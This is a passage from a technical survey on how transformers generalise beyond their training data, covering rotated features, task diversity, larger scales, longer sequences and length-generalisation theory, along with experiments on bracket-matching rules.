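Here u₁ is exactly v̄. For the query u₁, α₁ = c(1 − 1) = 0 and β₂₁ = c(0 − 0) = 0, so each feature gets half of the attention and the layer does no better than chance. Further training increases c but leaves both scores at zero. For the query u₂, the scores are c for u₂ and 0 for u₁. This is the same lead as in training, so the layer recognises u₂ as reliably as it does v₁ and v₂.

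Suppose training stops when the right feature gets 99% of the attention, and a test prompt has w·v₁ = 3 and w·v₂ = 1. The correct labels are 2.83 for u₁ and 1.41 for u₂. The layer outputs 2.12 for u₁, which is the average of the two labels, and 1.43 for u₂.

These test features are the training features rotated by 45 degrees, apart from the sign of u₂. Other rotations in the same plane give different results. The table shows the attention on the correct feature when the first test feature is v₁ rotated towards v₂ by the given angle and the second is v₂ rotated away from v₁ by the same angle.

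| Rotation | First feature as query | Second feature as query |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 99% |
| 22.5° | 91% | 99.6% |
| 45° | 50% | 99% |
| 67.5° | 28% | 91% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |

All these test features span the same plane as the training features, so the distance between the two spaces does not determine the error. At 67.5 degrees, the layer does worse than guessing on one query and well on the other. At 90 degrees, the test features are v₂ and −v₁, and changing the sign of one training feature is enough to make the layer do no better than guessing on both queries.

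If the test features are orthogonal to all the training features, Pu and u·v̄ are both zero and attention is uniform for every query, as it was for untrained queries in the margin example.

As in that example, the identity matrix generalises further here but has a larger norm. If W were c times the identity, the right feature would have the same lead c on every training query, and the layer would also recognise any test features at right angles to each other. But W would have Frobenius norm c√d, where d is the number of entries per feature, while the trained matrix has norm c√(K − 1). Gradient descent from zero selects the matrix with the smaller norm, so its implicit bias explains a failure to generalise here.

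The theorem covers one layer with a fixed value matrix and a merged key-query matrix. In small but complete transformers, Deng and colleagues found that the error sometimes rose steadily with the rotation angle and sometimes had two peaks. The two-peaked pattern fits the formula when a feature rotates through a direction outside the training space, because its matching score then falls and rises again as cos²θ.

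BERT, an early language model, showed similar patterns when its internal vectors were rotated in a paraphrase-detection task. BERT was also trained on fiction to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For three of four other genres, its error tended to rise as the texts became less similar to the fiction, but for travel writing it changed little. This supports the theory only loosely, because these models were classifying sentences rather than learning a task from examples in a prompt.

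### The number and variety of training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many tasks a model must see before it can solve new ones. They drew a fixed set of M weight vectors from a normal distribution and built every training prompt from them. The inputs had eight entries, the prompts held up to 16 examples, and the labels had noise of variance 0.25.

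Two ideal methods serve as reference points. The best method for the training tasks alone is a Bayesian estimator that averages the M known weight vectors, giving each one a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the noise variance. The best method for all tasks from the normal distribution is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

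Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and the prompt shows the pair (1, 3). The prediction from w = 1 is off by 2 and the prediction from w = −1 is off by 4, so the tasks get weights proportional to e⁻⁸ and e⁻³². The Bayesian estimator therefore predicts 1 for the input 1, while ridge regression predicts 3/1.25 = 2.4. If the true w is 3, more examples move the ridge prediction closer to 3 but leave the Bayesian prediction at 1.

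With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. The clearest sign of a threshold came from training on more prompts without adding tasks. Below about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra prompts generally made the model more specialised. At 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks and above, they brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the Bayesian estimator would have had a lower training loss.

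The threshold grew only moderately with the number of input entries, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for eight entries to 2¹⁶ for 32. It was lower in a smaller model, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and did not change when Raventós and colleagues trained that model four times as long. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold but reduced accuracy.

They suggest that some form of implicit regularisation lets models generalise beyond their training tasks. However, the result doesn't show implicit bias in the strict sense, because the two methods don't fit the training data equally well. Limited capacity may be part of the explanation, since the smaller model needed fewer tasks to generalise. But 32,768 tasks amount to only about 262,000 numbers, and the larger model had roughly 1.6 million parameters, so it had enough room to store them.

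*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorising to generalising in several settings, including one based on drawing balls from urns, so the shift is unlikely to be specific to regression.

The new tasks in Raventós and colleagues' experiments came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested tasks from a region excluded from training. The tasks' weight vectors all had length 1, so they lay on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and a cap with a half-angle of 180 degrees would be the whole sphere. The inputs had ten entries and each prompt had 50 examples.

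Models trained on tasks from caps of less than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the centre of the cap. The transition stayed near 120 degrees in models with two, three and ten layers, but came at about 135 degrees when the labels were noisy.

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere, so these models were trained on most kinds of task. But the transition occurred at about the same angle in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%, so the share of tasks covered doesn't fully explain the transition.

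The specialised models beat least squares on short prompts. With fewer than ten examples, least squares cannot determine ten weights, so it helps to know that w lies in a small cap. With ten or more noiseless examples, least squares is exact on every task and this knowledge does not help. It is also less useful when the cap is wider, which explains why variety favours the general method but not why the change comes near 120 degrees.

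The number of tasks also mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from caps of different sizes. With too few tasks, the models did badly even on new tasks inside the cap. With more tasks from a small cap, they generalised only within it, and with many tasks from a large cap, they generalised to the whole sphere. A large data set can therefore still lack the variety models need to generalise to new tasks.

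### Functions on a larger scale

Models that handle new directions of w may still fail when w is larger. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on functions such as a + bx. In the basic version, a, b and x were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. At test time, x stayed in that range, but a and b were drawn uniformly between −s and s. The labels had no noise, so two examples determine the function and least squares is exact at every scale.

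The table gives the mean squared error of models whose training inputs and coefficients covered different ranges.

| Test scale s | Trained on −1 to 1 | Trained on −5 to 5 | Trained on −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 10.36 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 1.61 | 0.49 |

Always answering 0 would give an error of 0.44 at scale 1 and 44 at scale 10. By comparison, the basic model is nearly perfect at scale 1 but only moderately better than this baseline at scale 10.

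With wider training ranges, the failure began at larger scales, but the models were less accurate on small functions. At scale 1, the error of the model trained on −10 to 10 was 29% of the error from always answering 0. A model trained on −100 to 100 had errors above 2,000 at every scale in the table, even though those scales were all well inside its training range.

This last failure probably comes more from the loss than from extrapolation. Squared error gives the most weight to large targets, and the average squared target in that model's training data was about 11 million. An error of 2,200 is only 0.02% of that, close to the 0.01% that the models trained on −5 to 5 and −10 to 10 reached by the same measure. Naim, Bolte and Asher also caution against treating this failure as a limit of the architecture.

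They trained a model without the final normalisation that most transformers apply before computing the output. This normalisation keeps the output within fixed bounds whatever the prompt contains, so a model that uses it cannot follow a linear function indefinitely. Even without it, the model's error rose from 0.000004 at scale 1 to 36 at scale 10. When they multiplied all the labels in a prompt by the same factor, the model's predictions grew by less than that factor, whereas least-squares predictions would grow in proportion.

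Attention may contribute to the problem. As the query moved out of the training range, the first layer's attention concentrated on fewer tokens, eventually the equivalent of about 1.8 tokens. In *SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2025), a model had to learn f(x) = x from a prompt that began with the input 100. It predicted 2.15 for an input of 0.78 and 0.96 for an input of 0.26. Like the new tokens in the margin example, a very large input can take nearly all the attention. *SSA* replaces the exponential in softmax with a slower-growing function that has trainable parameters, which improved results under such shifts.

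It is less certain that concentrated attention is the main cause. The failure remained when Naim, Bolte and Asher flattened the attention weights, both in trained models and throughout training, and when they replaced softmax with several alternatives, including linear attention. Since training on a narrow range does not penalise a model for failing to scale its answers, many internal methods could produce the same low training loss, and these experiments don't show which one the models learned.

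### Recovering a teacher model

In some settings, training provably finds a rule that generalises to almost any input. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a hidden teacher model produces the labels. For each output position, the teacher averages the inputs at K fixed positions, multiplies the result by a matrix V* and may then apply a ReLU or a similar function. For example, a teacher with K = 1 could copy the third item of every list. Some convolutional layers with average pooling also have this form.

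The student is a single softmax attention layer whose attention scores depend only on position. Its value and key-query matrices start at zero, and gradient descent trains both on the exact expected squared error. The theorem also assumes independent, normally distributed inputs, orthogonal position vectors, a small step size and sequences much longer than K. Under these conditions, the student's value matrix converges to V* and its attention weights converge to the teacher's. The excess training loss falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps.

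The guarantee for new data requires only that inputs and labels have finite second moments (a finite average squared size). For any ε > 0, after enough steps the student's expected loss exceeds the teacher's by at most ε. The number of steps grows as 1/ε² and also depends on the size of the new data. Because attention ignores the content of the inputs, an unusually large input cannot draw most of the attention, as it did in the scale-shift experiments. Once the student's matrices are close to the teacher's, their outputs are also close, and the difference grows at most in proportion to the size of the inputs.

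The theorem does not guarantee correct answers if the new labels follow a different rule. In that case, the student is about as wrong as the teacher. The theorem also does not cover new sequence lengths, since the number of positions is fixed.

Implicit bias also has little effect here. Normally distributed inputs vary in every direction, so any continuous function that matches the teacher throughout the training distribution must match it everywhere. The theorem's contribution is to show that gradient descent finds the solution.

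Zhang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the normally distributed inputs with exponentially distributed ones, and the results agreed with the theory. They also trained a student on images of handwritten digits, with a layer from a trained convolutional network as its teacher. The student recovered most of the teacher's attention pattern but missed parts of it at the top and bottom edges of the images. Those areas are almost entirely blank, so the training images contain little information about what the teacher does there.

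## Sequences longer than those in training

A model trained on short sequences can be correct on all longer ones only if a single setting of its weights is correct at every length. The training data must also disfavour settings that work only on short sequences, and gradient training must then find a setting that works at all lengths. Most theories of length generalisation address only the first two requirements.

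### Positions and distances absent from training

A model that learns a separate vector for each position has no useful vectors for positions beyond those seen in training, just as W's entries for the fourth and fifth places stayed at zero in the sorted-list example. Singh and colleagues trained one-layer copying models on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. When the token to copy was the one just before the last, models with learned position vectors reached 100% accuracy at those lengths but only about 7% on longer sequences, where guessing gives 5%. On the longer sequences, the models still attended to positions inside the training range. Neither weight decay nor stretching the table of position vectors to cover longer sequences helped.

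With rotary encoding, accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens, because the encoding captures only the distance between tokens, and "one place back" is the same distance at every sequence length.

Other rules are harder to extend to longer sequences. One example is copying a string after a separator, as in a c d b > a c d b. The next token to copy is always four places back for a string of four tokens, but twenty places back for a string of twenty. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, study a single head that uses only positions. They prove that if its scores depend only on distance and have a unique maximum, the head can generalise on a task only if the required distance settles on one value at nearly all positions. Looking back a fixed number of places meets this condition, but copying and reversing whole strings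 do not.

The encoding must also be able to favour the required distance. ALiBi, another relative encoding, subtracts an amount proportional to distance from each score, so by itself it can only favour one end of the sequence. In Singh and colleagues' experiments at 48 tokens, ALiBi models copied from one place back with about 97% accuracy, but from two places back with only 11% to 13%. Han and colleagues attribute the success at one place back to the tokens' content, which can keep the query from attending to itself.

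Han and colleagues also propose a test that requires no trained transformer. They fit a head's position scores at a short length, extend them to a greater one, and count how often the highest score falls in the right place. In 2,625 measurements on trained models, the test perfectly separated the combinations of encoding and task that generalised from those that did not. But it predicted no better than the familiar rule of thumb about relative and absolute encodings, so it is useful for explaining that rule. The theory does not cover sorting and addition because the right position in those tasks depends on the tokens' content.

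In experiments on longer sequences, both the positions and the distances between related tokens are often new. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, varied the distance while keeping every sequence at 256 tokens. Their eight-layer models had to copy ten tokens after a delay, with markers showing what to copy and where. In training, the delay ranged from 15 to 25 tokens. All the models did well on those delays. On other delays, the model without positional encoding, which can still infer order through causal attention, did best, and the one with rotary encoding did worst. Training on a wider range of delays helped, with diminishing returns.

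The poor result for rotary encoding is compatible with Singh and colleagues' findings, because the right distance is fixed in their task. Here it varies from one copy to the next, and the model has to infer it from the markers.

### Attention spread over more tokens

An attention head can give the correct token the highest score at every sequence length and still put little weight on it in long sequences. If the correct token's score is 5 higher than that of each of n other tokens, its attention weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + n), which approaches zero as n grows.

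| Rivals | Weight with an advantage of 5 | Advantage needed for a weight of 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 60% | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 11.9 |

This is known as dispersion or dilution, and it doesn't always change the answer. If the tokens are digits and the 10,000 other tokens are spread evenly over all ten, each wrong digit gets about 10% of the weight and the right digit about 11%, so the layer is usually still right. But if a wrong digit makes up 12% of the other tokens, it gets more weight than the right one.

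Longer training improves generalisation to longer sequences only slowly. In the two-by-two margin example, the score gap grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps. With a gap of c, the right token keeps at least half of the weight against up to eᶜ competing tokens, so this limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Raising it from a thousand competing tokens to a million would take about a thousand times as much training.

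One remedy is to multiply all scores by the logarithm of the sequence length. A scaled advantage of 5 among 11 tokens becomes 19.2 among 10,001 tokens, and the right token gets 99.995% of the weight. Several theories of length generalisation assume this scaling, which standard softmax attention lacks. If the advantage before scaling is a, the right token among n tokens gets nᵃ times the weight of each of its n − 1 rivals, so the remedy works at all lengths only if a is greater than 1.

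In Singh and colleagues' rotary models, the attention peak fell as sequences grew longer. Their fitted curve for copying from one place back gives the correct token 94% of the attention weight in a sequence of 12 tokens and 54% in a sequence of 48.

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, tested the effect of length on tasks where order does not matter, so that positional encoding could not explain the results. They trained one-layer models to retrieve the item with the highest value from inputs of up to 16 items. The table gives the models' accuracy on longer inputs, averaged over 100 training runs. The adaptive softmax adjusts how sharp attention is at test time.

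| Items | Plain model | With layer normalisation | With adaptive softmax | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 256 | 93.7% | 94.8% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 84.0% |
| 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.4% |

Layer normalisation addresses a side effect of dispersion. An average over many tokens varies less from input to input than an average over a few, so the later parts of the model receive values in a narrower range than in training. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, the spread of the attention output on random tokens without positional encoding shrank roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of tokens. The spread also shrank on ordinary sentences. Normalising the output restores its overall size but not the information lost in averaging, which may be why the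 gains are modest.

Rescaling can help more when the average keeps the relevant information. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, studied a task in which the model must give equal probability to every token that is absent from the input. They analysed a single layer with uniform attention. Suppose that on all inputs of one or two tokens, the layer gives all absent tokens equal scores, more than C above the score of any present token. Under a further condition on the size of these gaps, it then ranks tokens correctly at every length s, but the guaranteed gap shrinks to 2C/s. If C is 10, an absent token is guaranteed to be at least 7.4 times as likely as a present one at length 10, but only 1.2 times as likely at length 100. Normalising the attention output improved length generalisation in their experiments.

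Other remedies remove competing tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that softmax attention approaches an even spread as sequences grow if the scores stay bounded. The paper replaces softmax with a function that can give tokens exactly zero weight. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in language models at the million-token scale to dispersion. Its remedies include scaling the scores by the logarithm of the length and restricting attention to a shortlist of documents.

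### The short-program conjecture

Even if some weights work on longer sequences, others may fit the short training sequences equally well. Zhou and colleagues proposed a criterion for when training finds weights that work on both, based on the idea they used to explain the AND task, that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data. Programs in their language, RASP-L, have no loops, and the only arithmetic they can do with positions is to compare them or move to a neighbouring one.

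According to the conjecture, a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalise to longer sequences if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes this solution.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere.

Counting is an example of a task with a suitable program. Given the numbers 2 and 5, the model must write 2 3 4 5 and stop. It can look up the two numbers, stop if its latest output equals the second, and otherwise add 1 to that output. This program works however far apart the numbers are.

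| Task | Short program found | Result on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | yes | Nearly perfect up to length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Most frequent letter | yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training up to only 10 |
| Copying, all tokens different | yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sorting | yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 or more |
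| Copying, two tokens that repeat | no | Failure |
| Addition | no | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | no | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

The two copying tasks differ because an induction head can find the next token when every token occurs only once. If the string consists of repeated a's and b's, the model has to calculate the right position instead.

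The table alone is moderate evidence, since "no short program" means only that Zhou and colleagues could not write one. RASP-L is also not fully formalised, so it is hard to prove that none exists. Their ability to predict the effect of changing a task's format is more convincing. They labelled corresponding digits in addition problems with matching letters and compared two ways of writing the answer. Starting from the last digit allows a short program, because each carry depends only on the previous step. Most models trained on more than 40 digits in this format solved 50-digit problems with the longest possible chain of carries. Models trained to write the answer in the usual order, which requires a much longer program, failed on such problems.

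The conjecture also correctly predicted that more varied data could help with the usual order. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so a rule that handles only short chains fits them well. When Zhou and colleagues balanced the chain lengths in training, models generalised to longer problems. In counting, models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

Writing out intermediate steps can help or hurt. The model could learn parity at greater lengths when it wrote down the running parity. In the task of finding the most frequent letter, accuracy fell when the model wrote out steps that seem natural to people but have no short program.

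### From a conjecture to theorems about ideal learners

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their version replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, a precisely defined language whose programs count earlier positions that meet some condition and compare these counts. For example, a program can check that brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep by testing whether the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones stays between 0 and 4 throughout and ends at 0.

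The theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, it considers transformers of any width that can read up to n tokens and works as follows:

1. It keeps only the transformers that match the target function exactly on every input of up to n/2 tokens.
2. It gives each of these a penalty that grows with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of interactions between positions.
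3. It chooses one whose penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that for a certain class of functions, which includes those that C-RASP can express, the chosen transformer is right at all lengths up to n once n is large enough. The penalty stays bounded as n grows, which leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so long enough training inputs eliminate all of them. Conversely, for functions outside the class, this learner cannot both keep the penalty bounded and be right at all lengths up to n once n is large enough.

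The penalty on interactions between positions matters because positions far apart never occur together in short sequences, so the training data do not constrain how they interact. Ordinary training has no such explicit penalty, but Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that in wide models, standard starting weights keep these interactions small, so the penalty stands in for an implicit bias of ordinary training. This is plausible, but their theorem assumes the bias rather than deriving it from gradient descent. It also assumes that attention scores are scaled by the logarithm of the sequence length and that positions have the same effect wherever the task appears in the context.

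The theory nevertheless predicts experiments well. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) summarises the experiments as showing that transformers trained with SGD generalised to longer inputs on the problems that C-RASP with positional operations can express. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a related language, C\*-RASP, with a similar guarantee that also relies on an idealised learner.

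*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an apparent counterexample. C-RASP cannot express parity in general, but it can check whether a string contains an even number of a's if there are at most k of them. The theory therefore predicts success for every k, yet trained transformers fail even at k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that success may require an enormous amount of data. Their upper bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with k for this task, but only polynomially for checking whether there are more than k a's. Trained models did much better on the second task. These results fit the theory, but an upper bound cannot show that the parity task needs so much data.

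*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) examines how many tokens each prediction depends on. In its model of the data, the answer depends on k tokens somewhere in the sequence, and the rest are random. For example, if the sequence ends in a two-token phrase and the task is to find the token that followed that phrase earlier, k is five: the two tokens at the end, the same two where they appeared earlier, and the token after them.

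Their learner considers a class of functions similar to attention heads and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss on sequences from half the maximum training length up to the maximum. They proved that it generalises to longer sequences if k stays fixed as the sequences grow. Unlike the theorem by Huang, Yang and colleagues, this result allows mistakes on rare inputs. It also requires a form of locality, which real models usually lack. Position coupling can remove this requirement by giving related tokens the same position number. In string reversal, for example, the tokens of a b c > c b a get the numbers 1 2 3 0 3 2 1.

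In experiments on synthetic tasks, length generalisation improved steadily as Golowich and colleagues reduced k, the number of earlier tokens each prediction depends on. This supports their account, but a small k cannot be necessary in general, because Zhou and colleagues' models generalised well at finding the most frequent letter, which depends on the whole sequence.

### How long the training sequences must be

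*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) bounds the training length needed by showing that short inputs can stand in for long ones. For example, a layer that averages evenly over all tokens gives the same output for a million tokens with 30% a's and 70% b's as for ten tokens with three a's and seven b's. If two such layers agree on the short input, they also agree on the long one.

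For one-layer models with limited precision, agreement to within ε on all inputs of up to N tokens guarantees an error of order ε at every length, where N is of order

max(2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷v⁶τ²/ε²).

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest difference between distinct attention scores, and L a measure of the size of the weights. The position vectors repeat every Δ places, relative position matters only up to a distance of τ, and the vocabulary has v tokens.

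The first term is the length at which attention becomes completely sharp. The scores grow with the logarithm of the length, so beyond that point the weights of all lower-scoring tokens round to zero. With 16 bits and a smallest difference of 1, this takes 65,536 tokens, and with a difference of ½ it takes 4.3 billion. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the second term by 64. Izzo and colleagues confirmed experimentally that the required length rises with such quantities, but the lengths the formula gives are far too large to be practical estimates.

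Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate, from the size of a C-RASP program, a training length that guarantees generalisation to longer sequences, even for programs with only two layers of counting. The same is true of transformers with the corresponding precision.

The proof that no computable limit on training length exists uses equations in whole numbers, such as x·y = z. For any system of such equations, we can construct a program that accepts only strings whose letter counts solve the system, such as a string with two x's, three y's and six z's. If the system has no solution, the program rejects every string. If it has one, the training data must include an accepted string to distinguish the program from one that always rejects. With a computable limit on training length, we could therefore decide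 whether each system has a solution by checking every string up to that length, but no algorithm can do this for all systems.

This is a worst-case result, and some tasks are easier. Earlier work found polynomial bounds for programs with one layer of counting, such as one that checks whether a string has more a's than b's. Yang and colleagues also proved that for transformers with fixed precision, a length exponential in the size of the program is always enough and sometimes necessary. Zetzsche and colleagues then reduced the number of strings required from doubly exponential to exponential. They showed that the strings needed to tell two programs apart have short descriptions, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b".

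Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give explicit bounds for fixed-precision transformers without positional encoding. If two such models agree on every string of up to C tokens, they agree on all strings. As they read a string, the two models together pass through a series of states and can never return to one they have left. C limits the length of any such series, so if the models disagree on any string, they also disagree on one of at most C tokens.

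Suppose the learned model has L layers, width D and h entries per attention head, and the target model has L′, D′ and h′. The number format has F values and the vocabulary v tokens. C is then the smaller of

C₀ = r(L·D·F^(h+1) + L′·D′·F^(h′+1)) + 1

and

C₁ = (rL + v)! / ((rL)!·v!),

where r is a constant that depends on the number format. With two symbols, two layers and r = 100, C₁ is 20,301. With 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ even if r is only 1. For 8-bit numbers and heads with 64 entries, C₀ exceeds 10¹⁵⁶. The lemma can therefore say something useful about toy problems, but not about language models.

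Henry and colleagues give an error bound that is useful for choosing between many short strings and fewer long ones. It applies to learners that fit a random sample perfectly, including the guess-and-check learner behind the volume hypothesis. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of strings times the probability that a random string is long and varied enough to be informative. With two symbols and C = 15, this probability is at least 1 in 32,768 for strings of 15 tokens and at least 57% for strings of 30. Doubling the length from 15 to 30 therefore lowers the bound as much as having about 19,000 times as many strings. Experiments confirmed that a fixed number of training tokens can be much more useful when divided into longer strings.

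### What gradient training finds

None of these theorems shows that gradient descent reaches the weights in question. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out training dynamics, which are hard to analyse, and assume a learner that fits all strings up to a given length perfectly.

This omission matters because models trained on the same data can perform completely differently on longer sequences. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers without positional encoding to sort lists of a fixed length, usually 16 numbers. All the models reached nearly zero loss. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly and others failed completely. Only the models that failed, which had relied on both layers, generalised almost perfectly to longer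 lists when intact. The data and their order were the same in every run, so the starting weights determined which solution training reached. By changing the scale of the starting weights in each layer, the researchers could steer training towards either solution.

Models that used one attention layer could not sort consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in random order, even at the training length. Such lists were extremely rare in training, so this weakness hardly affected the loss. But the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list shrink as lists get longer, from an average of about 16 in a list of 32 numbers drawn from 1 to 512 to exactly 1 in a list of all 512. In models that used both layers, the first tended to handle small gaps and the second large ones.

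When the task was to find the smallest number, the models that used only one attention layer did better on longer lists, so more complex solutions do not always generalise better.

Singh and colleagues also found that training can miss a solution that generalises. When they removed softmax from their copying model, the model still fitted the short sequences, but training reached a minimum-norm solution that failed on longer ones. Han and colleagues report a similar problem with sinusoidal encoding, which represents positions by fixed waves. Some settings of the position scores would work at every length, but fitting the scores at a short length produces different settings.

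### A proof for chain-of-thought reasoning

A few results cover gradient descent. Izzo and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that one-layer transformers learn to select a few relevant tokens and can still do so in longer sequences. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for a harder task, in which the model must track a changing state and write down each step, producing a chain of thought.

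Suppose a clock has six positions, 0 to 5. It starts at 1, and the instructions are "forward 2" and then "forward 5". The model should write 3 and then 2. In the formal task, each instruction links two named variables, as in "b is a moved forward 2". To write the next state, the model has to find the latest state and the instruction that applies to it among all the other statements in the prompt.

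The model has one softmax attention layer followed by a feedforward network and uses no positional encoding. Gradient descent trains it on problems of a fixed short length, with the correct intermediate states included in the training data. How far it generalises depends on the kind of instruction:

- On the clock, exactly one instruction leads from any given position to any other. For tasks of this kind, the trained model solves problems of length up to d^c, where d is the greatest length the setting allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If d were 10,000 and c were ½, this would be 100 steps.
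- If the instructions instead rearrange n objects, many of them move an object from one given place to another. With five objects, there are 24 such rearrangements. The guarantee then extends only to a constant multiple of the training length.

The difference comes from how sharply attention concentrates on the two relevant statements. Training on the clock task makes attention very sharp, which counteracts its tendency to spread out in longer problems. In the rearrangement task, distracting statements still receive some attention. Experiments with a six-position clock and rearrangements of five objects showed the predicted difference.

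Huang, Wen and colleagues also proved that a model can learn to solve longer problems by training on its own solutions. Each stage of this training doubles the length it can solve, so eight stages take it from 4 steps to 1,024. In experiments on rearrangements, several stages raised performance to the level reached on the clock task.

The result is notable because a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot track rearrangements of five or more objects without writing down intermediate steps. This follows from a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. Earlier proofs about gradient descent and chains of thought covered only tasks without this difficulty, such as parity. But the training data includes the correct intermediate steps, which makes the problem much easier. The model only has to learn a single update and find the right statements each time. The proof does not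 show that it could discover useful steps by itself.

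## Experiments in which the data allow two rules

In the sorted-list example, selecting the last item and selecting the largest both fit every training list. Several research groups have built more complex tasks of this kind, trained dozens or hundreds of models on each task, and counted how many follow each rule on inputs where the rules give different answers.

### Equal numbers or proper nesting

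Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data:

- The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- The nesting rule also requires that, at every point in the string, the closing brackets so far do not outnumber the opening ones.

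Half of the training strings satisfy both rules, like `(()())`, and half satisfy neither, like `(()(`. Each model was trained on 200,000 different strings, shown five times each. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

The 1,000 test strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. For example, the equal-count rule accepts ))(( because it has two brackets of each kind. If we add 1 for each opening bracket and subtract 1 for each closing one, the running total is −1, −2, −1, 0, and the nesting rule rejects the string because the total falls below zero. OOD accuracy here is the share of test strings that a model rejects, so it is 0% under the equal-count rule and 100% under the nesting rule.

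| Layers | Models | OOD accuracy of 0% | OOD accuracy of 90% or more | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 72 |

24% of the models followed the equal-count rule perfectly and 10% came close to the nesting rule, but only three models rejected every test string. Li and colleagues conclude that models either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. Their plots show clusters, but 65% of the models belong to neither group, though some of these accept close to 0% of the test strings.

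On the test strings, eighteen of the remaining models followed a third rule, which accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket. This rule would fail on the training data, so these models must have used something else there. Li and colleagues suggest that the third rule is a remnant of early training that the models learned to suppress only on familiar strings. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned the equal-count rule.

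Weight decay favoured the nesting rule in two-layer models and the equal-count rule in three-layer models, so it did not consistently favour one rule as the simpler. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

The results also depended on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. Changing either one alone could shift OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

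### Attention patterns as predictors

Li and colleagues tried to use a model's attention on ordinary strings to predict which rule it follows. They looked for heads that distinguish violations, which are positions where the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones, from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head had an OOD accuracy above 50%. However, 32% of the models with an OOD accuracy above 50% had no such head.

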